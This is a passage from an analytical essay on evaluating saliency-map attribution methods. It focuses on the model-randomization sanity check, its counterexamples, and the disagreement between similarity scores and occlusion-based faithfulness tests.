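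The third premise is false as it stands. Suppose a method is given the same image and returns maps that look the same for a trained network M and a random network R. A user sees that M's map highlights a bird's beak and concludes that M recognizes the bird by its beak. R would have produced the same map, but it does not recognize birds at all, so the map alone cannot justify her conclusion. R is a counterexample even though nobody would deploy it, because a counterexample does not have to be typical. For instance, the number 2 disproves the claim that all primes are odd, although it is the only even prime.

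This reply shows that the method fails to separate one pair of networks. A defender of the method can answer that the user never relies on the map alone. She also knows, say, that the network classifies 95 percent of new images correctly, which already rules out R. But she doesn't know which accurate network she has. One might detect pneumonia in an X-ray from a shadow on the lung, and another from a label that one hospital prints in the corner. She needs a map that differs between those two networks, and a comparison with R doesn't directly show whether it does.

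The third premise then becomes the more reasonable claim that a test is informative about a use only if it compares networks that the user cannot already tell apart, or if we have reason to think its result carries over to such networks. The theorem of Sixt and colleagues provides such a reason, because it covers the z⁺ rule with trained weights as well as random ones. Without such a reason, neither a pass nor a failure carries over. We can show this by constructing a useless method that passes and a correct method that fails.

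### A method that passes and is useless

Suppose a method first measures a network's accuracy on a set of labelled photographs. If the accuracy is above 90 percent, the method returns the output of an edge detector for the image being explained. Otherwise it returns random noise.

This method would do as well on the check as any method could. For a trained network with 95 percent accuracy, it draws a crisp outline of the object. When the output layer is randomized, accuracy drops to chance and the method returns noise, so the similarity between the two maps is close to zero. But suppose two accurate networks recognize huskies, one by their fur and the other by the snow around them. The method would draw the same outline for both, as it would for any accurate network, so its maps can't be used to tell the two apart.

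Adebayo and colleagues never claimed that passing the randomization check is enough, so this does not refute them. But even the grey print of the weights, which also passes, would differ between the two husky networks.

No real method measures accuracy first, but a researcher could easily build a milder version of the example by accident. If a method multiplies an edge map by the network's confidence in the class, the map fades as randomization destroys that confidence, unless the researcher rescales the maps before comparing them. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raise a related worry in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed the randomization check in their experiments with specially designed tasks, and they suspect that the requirement may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

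### A method that fails and is correct

The second illustration is a method that marks a pixel 1 if turning it black changes the network's output and 0 if it does not. We apply it to a four-pixel picture with values (1, 1, 0, 0), so the first two pixels are white and the last two are already black. Each network multiplies the pixels by its weights and adds the results.

| Network | Weights | Output | Output after blackening pixel 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Map |
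|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | (2, 1, −1, 3) | 3 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Randomized | (−1, 2, 1, 1) | 1 | 2, −1, 1, 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Trained to ignore pixel 2 | (3, 0, 2, 1) | 3 | 0, 3, 3, 3 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

The trained and the randomized network get the same map, so the method fails the randomization check. Yet both maps are right, because each network's output depends on the two white pixels, and blackening an already black pixel changes nothing. The method is also sensitive to the model, since the third network does not use the second pixel and its map leaves that pixel out. The failure in this case comes from the choice of picture and networks.

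Yona and Greenfeld make the same point about MNIST, where the digit is the only thing in the image. A random network may well respond to the digit, which also seems to be the correct thing to highlight for the trained network. If the saliency maps for the two networks agree, that "says nothing about the saliency method". They suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where many photographs show a single object in the centre.

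A map of what a random network responds to can hold real information, because random networks provide usable features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, therefore rejects the view that such a network has nothing to explain and its map should be empty. The book instead requires that the map depend strongly on the model.

Chaszczewicz (2023) concludes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that failing the check does not prove that a method is generally insensitive to the weights. The third row of the table shows why this is right. She attributes failure to the network's built-in biases, which for some combinations of method and task are strong enough to produce something that looks like an explanation. That account is too broad, because with the z⁺ rule the similarity comes from how the method distributes relevance, whatever the task.

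The defence that a map is correct for both networks also depends on what the map is meant to show. The method in the table shows only which pixels affect the output at all. The map is therefore a poor guide, for both networks, to how much each pixel contributed or in which direction. The first white pixel, for example, raises the trained network's output by 2 and lowers the randomized network's by 1. Anyone who defends a method this way has to specify what its maps show and accept that they show nothing more detailed.

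### Parameters and functions

So far, a different network has meant one with different weights. But networks with different weights can compute the same function, as the example of two swapped hidden units showed.

For example, a small network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. Unit A computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and has an output weight of 3, and unit B computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and has an output weight of −1. For the input (3, 1), A gives 5 and B gives 4, so the output is 3 × 5 − 4 = 11. We can swap the two units in two ways.

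| Change | Input weights of the units, in order | Output weights | Output for (3, 1) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, −1), (1, 1) | 3, −1 | 11 | (5, −4) |
| Swap the units with all their connections | (1, 1), (2, −1) | −1, 3 | 11 | (5, −4) |
| Swap only the output weights | (2, −1), (1, 1) | −1, 3 | 7 | (1, 4) |

The full swap changes all six weights, but the network gives the same output for every input because it adds the same two terms in a different order. Swapping only the output weights changes just two weights but produces a different function. How much the weights change is therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation should change.

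Sundararajan and colleagues turned this into a requirement they call implementation invariance. An attribution method should give identical results for any two functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. They argue that attribution assigns credit or blame for the output to the inputs, and that this task makes no reference to how the network is built. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that scores from methods that violate this requirement may carry information about things such as the architecture.

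Some well-known methods do break it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of two small networks,

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The two networks, f and g, have the same layout and differ only in where they subtract the 1. Their inner parts give different values when x₁ is below 1, but the outer ReLU then gives zero in both, so f and g always give the same output. For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of zeros, both outputs are 1, and Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, because the final unit in f halves the contributions of both inputs, which are 3 and −1, while g subtracts the 1 from the first input alone. LRP also gives different answers for the two networks.

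Replacing the parameters of f with those of g would change DeepLIFT's scores but not the network's behaviour. A test that rewards any response to the parameters would count this change in DeepLIFT's favour. Adebayo and colleagues describe the check as a test of sensitivity to parameters because the parameters encode what the model has learned. But a method that explains outputs needs to be sensitive to the function, and we cannot tell from a pass whether it is sensitive to the function or only to the parameters.

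Implementation invariance cannot replace the check, because it requires only that equivalent networks get the same map and doesn't test whether the map changes when it should. An edge detector satisfies it, since its output is the same for all networks. A method can even meet the requirement, pass the check and still be useless. The method that measures accuracy before drawing edges does so, because equivalent networks have equal accuracy.

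People sometimes care about more than the function a network computes. An engineer who wants to repair a particular layer has to know how the network arrives at its output, so she has to treat f and g as different. That is a fair reason to study the internals, but a saliency map over the input is an indirect way to study them. A user who reads the map as an account of which pixels led to the prediction has no use for differences that never affect any prediction.

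The distinction matters less when a method fails the check than when it passes. Randomizing a whole network almost certainly changes its function, so a map that stays the same fails to reflect a change in behaviour as well as in weights, unless it is correct for both networks. Randomizing one layer is less clear-cut. Binder and colleagues reason that changed parameters alter the model's predictions, and that altered predictions should alter the explanation. But the effect on predictions can be weak, as they found in a network with connections that bypass the randomized layer.

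*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* reports that shuffling the weights of a single layer produced a map whose rank correlation with the original was 0.92 in one case and only about 0.1 in several others. The high correlation may mean that the map failed to reflect a real change in the distances being explained. It may equally mean that shuffling that layer hardly changed those distances, in which case the map should have stayed about the same. To tell which, a researcher would have to report how much the network's output changed as well as how much the map changed.

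## Whether the check imitates any fault found in practice

A deployed network might sometimes end up with random weights by accident. The randomized network in the check would then have a real counterpart, and the comparison would have some practical relevance. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes such an accident, in which a coding error re-initializes the weights, giving them fresh random starting values, just before the network makes predictions. Three of the four authors had worked on the longer 2018 paper, and here they asked which attribution methods help an engineer find which faults.

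"Debugging Tests for Model Explanations" sorts faults by where they enter. Data contamination is a defect in the training data, such as wrong labels or a background that indicates the class. Model contamination is a defect in the parameters, which the paper tests by re-initializing weights. Test-time contamination is a defect in the input to the finished network, such as images of a kind absent from its training data. Contaminated data produce a faulty network that is still a plausible model, since it results from training on real data, whereas re-initialization produces the kind of network that Binder and colleagues call implausible.

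### Re-initialized layers in VGG-16

The model contamination experiment is top-down randomization under another name. The group ran it on a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, using 200 images. Explanations from Guided Backpropagation, Deep Taylor Decomposition and LRP-SPAF, a preset combination of LRP rules, hardly changed when the upper layers' weights were randomized. The same was true of Deconvnet, an older method related to Guided Backpropagation, and of PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate the useful signal in each layer's input and pass only that back. These results agree with the rank-one theorem of Sixt and colleagues. The gradient, its variants and Integrated Gradients did better.

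The check's result applies directly here, because the test and the fault are the same operation. An engineer whose network had lost the trained weights in its upper layers would get a normal-looking map from Guided Backpropagation. In their appendix, however, Adebayo and colleagues concede that the fault "will lead to observable accuracy differences", and say they wanted to find out how well maps distinguish networks with different parameters. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) argue that this fault makes predictions wrong, so monitoring the loss and standard performance metrics is enough to detect it. They would rather test explanations on networks that predict correctly for the wrong reasons.

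### What quality testers noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also studied whether people notice such faults. Their 54 participants, most with some experience of machine learning, played quality testers at a company that sells networks for recognizing animals. They looked at dogs of four breeds at a time, with the network's predicted breed and a saliency map for each, and rated whether the network was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They also gave a reason, choosing one of four prepared answers or writing their own.

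The maps came from the gradient, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. The group used the randomization check to narrow down the candidates, so these methods had done relatively well on it.

The network was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to tell ten breeds apart. Besides a normal version, the participants saw one with a re-initialized last layer, one trained on random labels, and one trained on pictures in which each breed always had the same background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. They also saw the normal network applied to breeds that it had never learned. The paper states these median ratings:

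| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on fixed backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One of the medians for random labels must be wrong. The appendix gives SmoothGrad a mean rating of 1.31 in that condition, but a median of 2 on a scale that starts at 1 requires a mean of at least 1.5. The appendix mean for Integrated Gradients is 1.94, so the paper may have swapped the last two medians, though the ratings are low in either order.

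For the re-initialized network and the unfamiliar breeds, the paper plots the ratings without stating medians. Participants conclusively rejected the re-initialized network because of its predicted labels, and rarely because of the maps. This is unsurprising, since four random guesses among ten breeds are all correct only about once in 10,000 tries, and anyone who can tell very different breeds apart would notice the errors.

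Since the participants saw labels and maps together, the study does not show whether they could recognize the fault from the maps alone. The group points out that people might rely less on labels in a task they know nothing about. For example, a layperson cannot see that a network has misread an X-ray. Even then, the company could count the network's errors on X-rays with known diagnoses, which is cheaper and more reliable than asking people to inspect heatmaps.

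### Lost weights in real software

Adebayo and colleagues cite only the 2018 paper, not an incident, when they introduce accidental re-initialization. No published account seems to describe a deployed network running with re-initialized weights. But the ways part of a network can become random are well documented.

The clearest case comes from transfer learning, where an engineer takes a network trained for one task, adds a new output layer with random weights and trains the result for another task. Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting*, a help page for a fine-tuning library, explains that if she trains small add-on weights instead of the whole network, the software may save them without the new layer. Each time she loads the network, it then gets a different random output layer, exactly as in the first step of the top-down cascade, and gives completely different results.

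The library tries to work out which layers to save, and the loading software prints a warning about newly initialized weights. But the warning also appears when nothing is wrong, because the software prints it before loading the add-ons. Hugging Face tells users that it is most likely nothing to worry about, so an engineer could easily learn to ignore it. The page's advice is to run some validation after loading.

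Poor scores also made one user suspicious in a fast.ai forum thread, *How are the last fully connected layers initialized in a pretrained model?* The user had placed ImageNet objects on new backgrounds, got nearly random predictions and wondered whether the software had re-initialized the last layers. This guess was never confirmed, and the unusual backgrounds might explain the errors just as well.

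Errors in saving and loading models are common enough to show up in bug reports. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) collected 77 reproducible bugs that gave wrong results without a crash or error message in Keras, a widely used programming interface for neural networks. About 13 percent of the bugs involved saving or reloading. In their leading example, a tiny network classified four points with 100 percent accuracy before saving and 50 percent after reloading.

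They attribute the drop to a change in the weights, but don't say that the weights became random. The printed output gives reason to doubt that the weights changed at all. The network's loss was zero both before and after reloading, and with this loss function, zero means that the network gives practically all the probability to the correct class each time. So it seems more likely that the weights stayed the same and the reloaded program calculated the accuracy incorrectly.

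Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, planted faults in vision networks and asked an AI agent to find and repair them. On one network, the agent reported no fault when the planted fault had lowered accuracy by one to three points. It stopped missing these faults when it received reference statistics for the network's internal activations.

They think trained vision networks rarely fail in deployment because of bad weights, though they give no count of real failures to support this. They list likelier causes, including images that arrive with the colour channels in the wrong order and conversion software that stores a weight array with its axes swapped, neither of which makes any weight random.

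Two of their planted faults resemble the check more closely. One resets the running statistics in 30 percent of the normalization layers to 0 and 1, and the other overwrites eight rows of a weight array with noise. A simple script that looks for rows of unusual size and sets them to zero recovered 94 to 100 percent of the score lost to the noise. Inspecting the weights may therefore be enough to find random ones.

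Random weights could go unnoticed for longer if they were present during training. The appendix to *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* lists a fault in which a layer accidentally stays fixed while the rest of the network trains. If that layer starts with random weights, the finished network may still be fairly accurate, because random layers provide usable features and the other layers can adapt to them. The paper reports no experiment on this fault. The model-randomization check does not imitate it, because the check randomizes a layer after training, when the other layers can no longer adapt. Comparing the layer's weights before and after training would immediately reveal the fault.

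### Faults that leave accuracy high

An engineer needs an explanation more when a network does well on the usual tests. Adebayo and colleagues built such a case by training a network on pictures with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network was 97 percent accurate on test pictures made in the same way. It was just as accurate on the backgrounds alone, so it had learned to recognize the backgrounds. The test on backgrounds alone also measures accuracy, but an engineer must already suspect the background to think of running it.

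The group compared each method's maps with two masks. The plain mask assigns all relevance to the background and none to the animal. The weighted mask is the plain mask multiplied by the same method's map for the background alone. The table lists the SSIM for five methods, including VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image. The second column comes from the experiment on VGG-16, and the others come from a smaller network trained on the birds and dogs.

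| Method | Reacts to random upper layers | SSIM with plain mask | SSIM with weighted mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| VarGrad | Yes | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| Guided Backpropagation | No | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| LRP-SPAF | No | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Guided Backpropagation marked the background about as well as the gradient did, and LRP-SPAF about as well as Integrated Gradients. So methods that did well on the randomization check had no clear advantage with this fault. But the scores are weak evidence that any of the methods detected the fault. They measure how well the faulty network's maps match a mask, not how they differ from a healthy network's maps, so we cannot tell whether the fault changed the maps. Even an edge detector would partly match the weighted mask, because the visible bamboo has the same edges whether or not a dog stands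 in front of it.

In the user study, most participants who saw the network trained on fixed backgrounds said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but they rejected this network less clearly than the other faulty ones. Those who saw Integrated Gradients maps rated it 3.05 on average, slightly above the 2.81 they gave the normal network. The paper does not test whether that difference could be due to chance, but the ratings provide no evidence that these maps helped people find the fault.

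Wrong training labels are an even subtler fault. The group flipped 10 percent of the labels in the training set of birds and dogs, which lowered accuracy on new images from 94 to 88 percent. For the training images with flipped labels, they compared this network's maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels. The maps were similar for every method (SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99), including the gradient and Integrated Gradients, so sensitivity to random weights did not make a method sensitive to this fault.

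It is less clear that the maps should have differed. The network reached 93.2 percent accuracy in training. If the group measured this against the faulty labels, the correctly labelled images could account for at most 90 points. The other 3.2 points or more must have come from flipped labels, so the network had learned at least 32 percent of them, but perhaps not many more. On an image whose flipped label it had not learned, the network would still have given the right answer, so a map like the healthy network's could be correct. A stricter test would use only images on which the two networks disagree.

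Influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects a network's predictions, looked more promising for finding the mislabelled images themselves. In a small trial with 50 mislabelled examples, the group ranked the training images by how much each one influenced the network's prediction for that same image, and had to check 11 percent of the set on average.

The test-time experiment also used only trained networks. The group gave a clothing picture from Fashion MNIST to a network trained on that dataset and to one trained on handwritten digits. The two gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.70 but a rank correlation of 0.001. Someone comparing the maps by eye could think that the two networks relied on the same parts of the picture, although the pixel rankings were unrelated. An engineer who had loaded the digit network by mistake might therefore miss the error in the heatmap,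 but she would notice the low accuracy.

Accuracy is less helpful when a fault affects only a few inputs. Idahl and colleagues trained a language model to tell positive from negative film reviews after removing every negative sentence with the word "movie" from the training data. On test sentences containing the word, the model was right 47.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing. But fewer than 3.3 percent of the test sentences contained it, so the fault could lower overall accuracy by less than two points. Only explanations of the model's predictions on those sentences can show that it relies on the word. Finding the fault therefore depends on which sentences an engineer examines as well as on the attribution method, and randomizing the weights tests only the method.

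## Why the similarity score disagrees with occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues tested whether the attribution method with the lowest similarity score in a model-randomization check is a good choice for an engineer who wants to know what her network relies on. They scored the same methods with top-down randomization and with an occlusion test of faithfulness, and the methods that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other.

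### Two rankings of the same methods

The experiments used the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set and three trained convolutional networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. The occlusion test replaced the 30 square regions of each image with the highest average attribution, one after another, with the same regions from a blurred copy. After each replacement, it recorded the network's softmax score, the probability the network assigns to a class. This probability falls quickly if the attribution method has found the regions that affect the network's output most.

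The squares were 15 pixels wide in the main experiment and 8 in a second one. Thirty of the larger squares cover at most 13 percent of a standard 224 by 224 pixel image. Binder and colleagues chose blurring because it removes texture but keeps the colours, which makes the picture less unusual than a patch of random pixels would.

For the other ranking, Binder and colleagues reset the weights of the same networks in blocks, starting at the output, and measured the SSIM between each method's maps before and after. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants ranked clearly above the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients under occlusion, but clearly below them under randomization. Binder and colleagues had expected more agreement, because they see gradually randomizing the network as the counterpart of gradually randomizing the image. They offer several causes for the disagreement,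 one concerning the score and the rest concerning what randomization leaves unchanged.

### Noise lowers the score

SSIM is the product of two fractions. The left-hand one compares the average brightness of two patches, and the right-hand one, (2c + C₂) / (s² + t² + C₂), compares their patterns through their covariance c and variances s² and t². Theorem 1 of Binder and colleagues covers patches with fixed means and a covariance that is zero or positive. For these, the expected size of the SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero, and that minimum is at most

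C₂ / (s² + t² + C₂).

The left-hand fraction is at most 1 in absolute value, because |2ab| ≤ a² + b² for any two patch means a and b. The right-hand fraction increases with c, so for c ≥ 0 it is smallest at c = 0.

For maps scaled to run from 0 to 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009. If both variances are 0.01, the bound is 0.0009/0.0209, or about 0.043. A program that ignored the network and drew a random number for every pixel would score very well.

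Real maps can mix a pattern with noise. Suppose randomization leaves a method's pattern unchanged, but the maps from before and after randomization contain unrelated noise. We keep each map's total variance at 0.01. The covariance between the two maps is then the variance of the shared pattern.

| Share of the variance due to the pattern | Covariance | Right-hand fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 1 |
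| 50% | 0.005 | 0.52 |
| 25% | 0.0025 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.043 |

In every row but the last, randomization does not change the pattern at all. A method without noise could also get 0.52 if randomization had changed its pattern, so we cannot tell from the score alone whether 0.52 reflects noise or a changed pattern.

Using a different similarity score does not help. Binder and colleagues prove the same result for the Spearman correlation, which is zero for unrelated maps. They also use the mean squared difference between maps, after scaling each map so that its average squared value is 1. On this score, unrelated maps that average zero differ by 2, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients scored close to 2 in their experiments. Binder and colleagues take this as a sign of noise, but maps that had changed completely for good reasons would also score 2.

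They attribute the noise to the gradient itself, which in deep ReLU networks varies from pixel to pixel much like random noise. Gradient times input is noisy for the same reason, and so, to a lesser degree, are methods that average many gradients, such as Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

However, unlike a random number generator's output, the gradient is always the same for a given network and image, and it correctly measures how the class score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. If it looks completely different after randomization, that is because the weights are different. Theorem 1 shows that a low score is easy to get and is therefore poor evidence that a map contains anything useful, but it does not show that the gradient's low score is wrong.

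The risk is greatest when someone adjusts a method to lower its similarity score. In their conference version, Binder and colleagues warn that this could select the noisier settings. Zimmermann and Loho cite the check's shortcomings and treat it as a complementary diagnostic, but they still call the SplitLRP setting with the lowest similarity the "best". They may be right that this setting depends most on the weights, but a noisier map would also have lowered the score.

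The ranking of the methods can also depend on the score. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) introduces an image network with built-in saliency maps and compares maps for 28 images before and after full randomization. One of the methods is RISE, which hides random parts of an image many times and averages the hiding patterns, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% of patches |
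|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

RISE hardly changed by cosine similarity, but the overlap of its most important patches fell to about 0.10, the level expected of unrelated rankings. The cosine is high because RISE maps are smooth, and two nearly flat maps point in almost the same direction even if their small bumps are in different places. *qZACH-ViT* warns against relying on the cosine alone, but it also describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly sensitive method under all of its measures, which its own rank correlation and overlap results contradict.

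### What the lower layers ignore

Noise makes some maps look more changed than they are. Binder and colleagues also argue that some maps should stay similar, because top-down randomization leaves the lower layers intact until the end. They write the partly randomized network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the part still trained and g is the random part above it. If a pixel does not affect φ(x), it cannot affect the class score, whatever g is. A faithful method must therefore give that pixel a score near zero before and after randomization, so the maps will agree there.

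How much this raises the similarity depends on the score. Suppose φ ignores half the image and the two maps are unrelated in the other half.

- SSIM is exactly 1 for a patch where both maps are zero, because only the constants remain in the formula. The average over the image is therefore about 0.5.
- The rank correlation of absolute values is 6/7, or about 0.86, because the same half of the pixels comes last in both rankings. The black pixels that Sundararajan and Taly removed from their digits had the same effect.
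- The rank correlation with signs is 0 if positive and negative scores are equally common, because the zeros then sit in the middle of both rankings.

So this cause matters for SSIM and for absolute values, but hardly at all for signed rank correlations.

Binder and colleagues took a trained VGG-16, kept the layers up to layer 12 and randomized the rest with five different sets of weights. In LRP maps of three photographs, the outlines of a fish, a golf ball and a flagstick still stood out after randomization, while a lake and the grass stayed faint. They then explained the summed activations of layer 12 without using the layers above it, and the lake and the grass were already faint in that map.

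This fits their argument, but all the maps come from LRP. Sixt and colleagues showed that many forms of LRP produce much the same map regardless of the relevance passed down from the upper layers. The lasting outlines could therefore come from the lower layers or from LRP itself. An occlusion test on the randomized networks would help distinguish the two by testing directly whether the networks' outputs depend on the lake.

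Binder and colleagues argue that some similarity between the maps is unavoidable, but they do not establish how much. Their conclusion that only a less faithful explanation could score better on the check therefore follows only for a method whose maps already differ as much as a faithful method's can. Another method's maps could be much more similar than necessary because the method really does ignore the upper layers. The argument also does not apply at the end of the cascade, when no trained layers are left. It therefore does not explain the bone X-ray result from Adebayo's group, where Guided Backpropagation produced virtually the same map for a trained network and for a completely random one.

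### Connections around the randomized layer

In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to its input, so the input reaches the next block both through the block's weights and through a skip connection that bypasses them. Randomizing a layer inside the block changes only the path through the weights.

Binder and colleagues randomized single layers at four depths in a ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. For three images, they compared all 1,000 class scores before and after randomization. The two sets of scores were clearly correlated, so the network still behaved much as it had before.

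LRP can compute separate maps for the skip connection and the weighted route. Randomizing a layer in the last block left the skip connection's map practically the same but changed the weighted route's map a great deal. The weighted route contributed less, so the total map barely changed. For example, suppose the skip connection gives two regions of an image the scores 3 and 1. The weighted route adds 0.4 and −0.2 before randomization, and −0.3 and 0.5 after it. Both weighted scores change sign, but the totals go from 3.4 and 0.8 to 2.7 and 1.5, so the first region still scores higher.

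Suppose the network near the image is approximately A(x) + B(x), where only A depends on the randomized weights. If the explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations, B's explanation must appear in the maps from both before and after randomization. A method that removed it would do better on the randomization check but describe the network less accurately.

This explanation is convincing when only one layer is randomized. It explains less of the ranking gap, because Binder and colleagues measured that gap with top-down randomization. That procedure also randomizes every layer above, so the skip connection's signal passes through random weights before it reaches the class scores. EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50 both have skip connections, yet the gradient methods still scored well on them.

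### Strong activations stay strong

The lower layers pass up activations of very different sizes, and random weights tend to preserve the differences. Theorem 2 of Binder and colleagues makes this precise for a single unit whose weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. The unit has two groups of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least K times as big as every activation in the other. The theorem concerns the probability that the group with the smaller activations still contributes more to the unit.

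Each group's contribution is a weighted sum, and with normal weights the sum is normally distributed as well. The ratio of two such sums follows a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has much heavier tails than a normal one. The theorem gives the probability as the tail of this distribution beyond K,

P(Z ≥ K) = 1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π, with γ = √(size of small group / size of large group).

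For groups of equal size and K = 10, this is about 0.032.

The printed theorem does not quite match its proof. The theorem describes a joint event, in which the large group's sum is positive and the small group's sum is at least as great. The proof in the supplement assumes that the large group's sum is positive, so 0.032 is a conditional probability. That sum is positive only half the time, so the joint probability is about 0.016. The theorem also states an exact value, although the proof derives only an upper bound. Both errors overstate the chance that the small group's sum is at least as great as the large group's, so correcting them helps the argument.

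Another correction has the opposite effect. A map of absolute values shows the size of each group's contribution but not its sign. The probability that the small group's contribution is larger in size is twice the conditional probability. The table gives upper bounds for all three.

| K | Small inputs per large input | Joint event, as printed | Given a positive large sum | Small group larger in size |
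|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.046 | 0.093 | 0.186 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.074 | 0.148 | 0.295 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.156 | 0.313 | 0.626 |

Strong activations usually dominate when they are ten times as large as the weak ones, but if they are only twice as large and the weak ones are nine times as numerous, the weak ones may well contribute more. The theorem therefore matters only if the activations in real networks are unequal enough.

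Binder and colleagues checked this on their three networks with 1,000 images. In each layer, they compared the strongest 5, 10 or 15 percent of activations with the weakest 10 to 50 percent. The probabilities they found were low, partly because ReLU units output many zeros. In most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30 percent of the activations were zero. But the comparison leaves out the activations in between, which also contribute to the next layer.

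The last step leads from activations to saliency maps. When two inputs both push an active unit up, the one that pushes harder receives at least as large a score. The paper proves this for gradient times input, for one LRP rule and for Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over all possible subsets of the other inputs. Regions with strong activations should therefore stay bright in the map, whatever random weights the layers above have. The theorem covers only one unit, so the evidence for whole networks consists of pictures of the maps.

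The proof covers both gradient times input and LRP, yet their results differed widely in the comparison, so strong activations cannot explain why the check separates them. Of the causes Binder and colleagues propose, noise is the best candidate explanation.

### Why the scores cannot rank methods

A method's similarity score depends on whether the method responds to the weights, but also on how noisy its maps are and how much of the original network remains after randomization. If the gradient scores 0.1 and an LRP variant scores 0.4, the gradient may depend more on the weights, or its maps may just be noisier. Binder and colleagues are right that such a difference does not make the gradient the better method.

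A newer comparison also found no clear relation between the two kinds of test. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) tested nine methods on four image networks. They removed pixels from an image, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked the class probability to get a deletion curve. For the insertion curve, they tracked the probability while adding pixels in the same order to a blurred image. Their faithfulness score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. For the randomization check, they averaged the rank correlation between the maps from the trained and randomized networks, using 100 images.

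Grad-SHAP, a gradient method, had a rank correlation of only 0.015 but the second-lowest faithfulness. NEMt, which trains a second network to produce the maps, had the highest rank correlation, 0.186, and the third-highest faithfulness. If we count rank correlations closer to zero as better, the two orderings of the nine methods have a Spearman correlation of about −0.47. If we count lower values as better, including negative ones, it is about 0.17. Nine methods are too few for firm conclusions, but neither result is evidence that one could choose a faithful method by its randomization score.

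The most faithful method was their own, Ra-NEM. It also trains a second network to draw the maps, and this training directly maximizes an estimate of the area under the curves, so it is not surprising that Ra-NEM ranked first on that measure.

Møller and colleagues also take the second network's low randomization score of 0.051 as a sign that it does more than outline the object. This doesn't follow, because the second network works from the internal features of the network it explains, and random weights scramble those features. Even a second network that had only learned to outline objects would then produce a different output, unless someone retrained it on the scrambled features.

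Comparing maps can also miss changes in the calculation behind them. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes a backward pass as a large set of routes from the output to the pixels, each with a probability, and measures the distance between the routes in the trained network and those in the randomized one. Under top-down randomization, this distance distinguished the two networks even where their maps still looked alike. So a similar map does not prove that the method's calculation did not depend on the weights. This is of limited use to someone reading the map, though, because she cannot see the routes, and the two networks' maps would look alike to her.

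### What replaces the hidden region

The disagreement would count as evidence against the randomization check only if occlusion tests measured faithfulness well. Binder and colleagues concede that occluded images are partly implausible and that the result depends on how one hides a region. They hid regions only by blurring them.

Blurring could well favour the methods that won. It barely changes a patch of clear sky but changes a patch containing a sharp outline much more. A map that highlights outlines, as Guided Backpropagation's maps do, will therefore pick the patches that blurring alters most. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single object in the centre, so a map that outlines the object will often mark a region that the network uses, even if the map does not depend on the upper layers. Guided Backpropagation could therefore do well under occlusion while ignoring the upper layers,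 in which case the two tests would not contradict each other. Running a plain edge detector through the same occlusion test would show how much of the method's success requires a network, but Binder and colleagues do not include one.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 replacements for deleted pixels on a ResNet-50, including black, the average colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and changes to the image's frequency spectrum. Across 14,000 explanations, the deletion ranking of attribution methods changed greatly from one replacement to another. The ranking was just as unreliable on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, in a test with nine replacements and 6,000 explanations. A researcher could therefore favour a particular method through the choice of replacement.

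The insertion rankings were steadier on the ResNet-50 and slightly unstable on the transformer, but steady rankings aren't necessarily accurate. An insertion test starts with an image in which everything has been replaced, and on average about 80 percent of the insertion score came from images that were far from normal for the network. Picard and colleagues suspect that the rankings agree because they mostly reflect how quickly each method moves the images out of this abnormal range. In deletion tests, most of the score came from images that were still close to normal.

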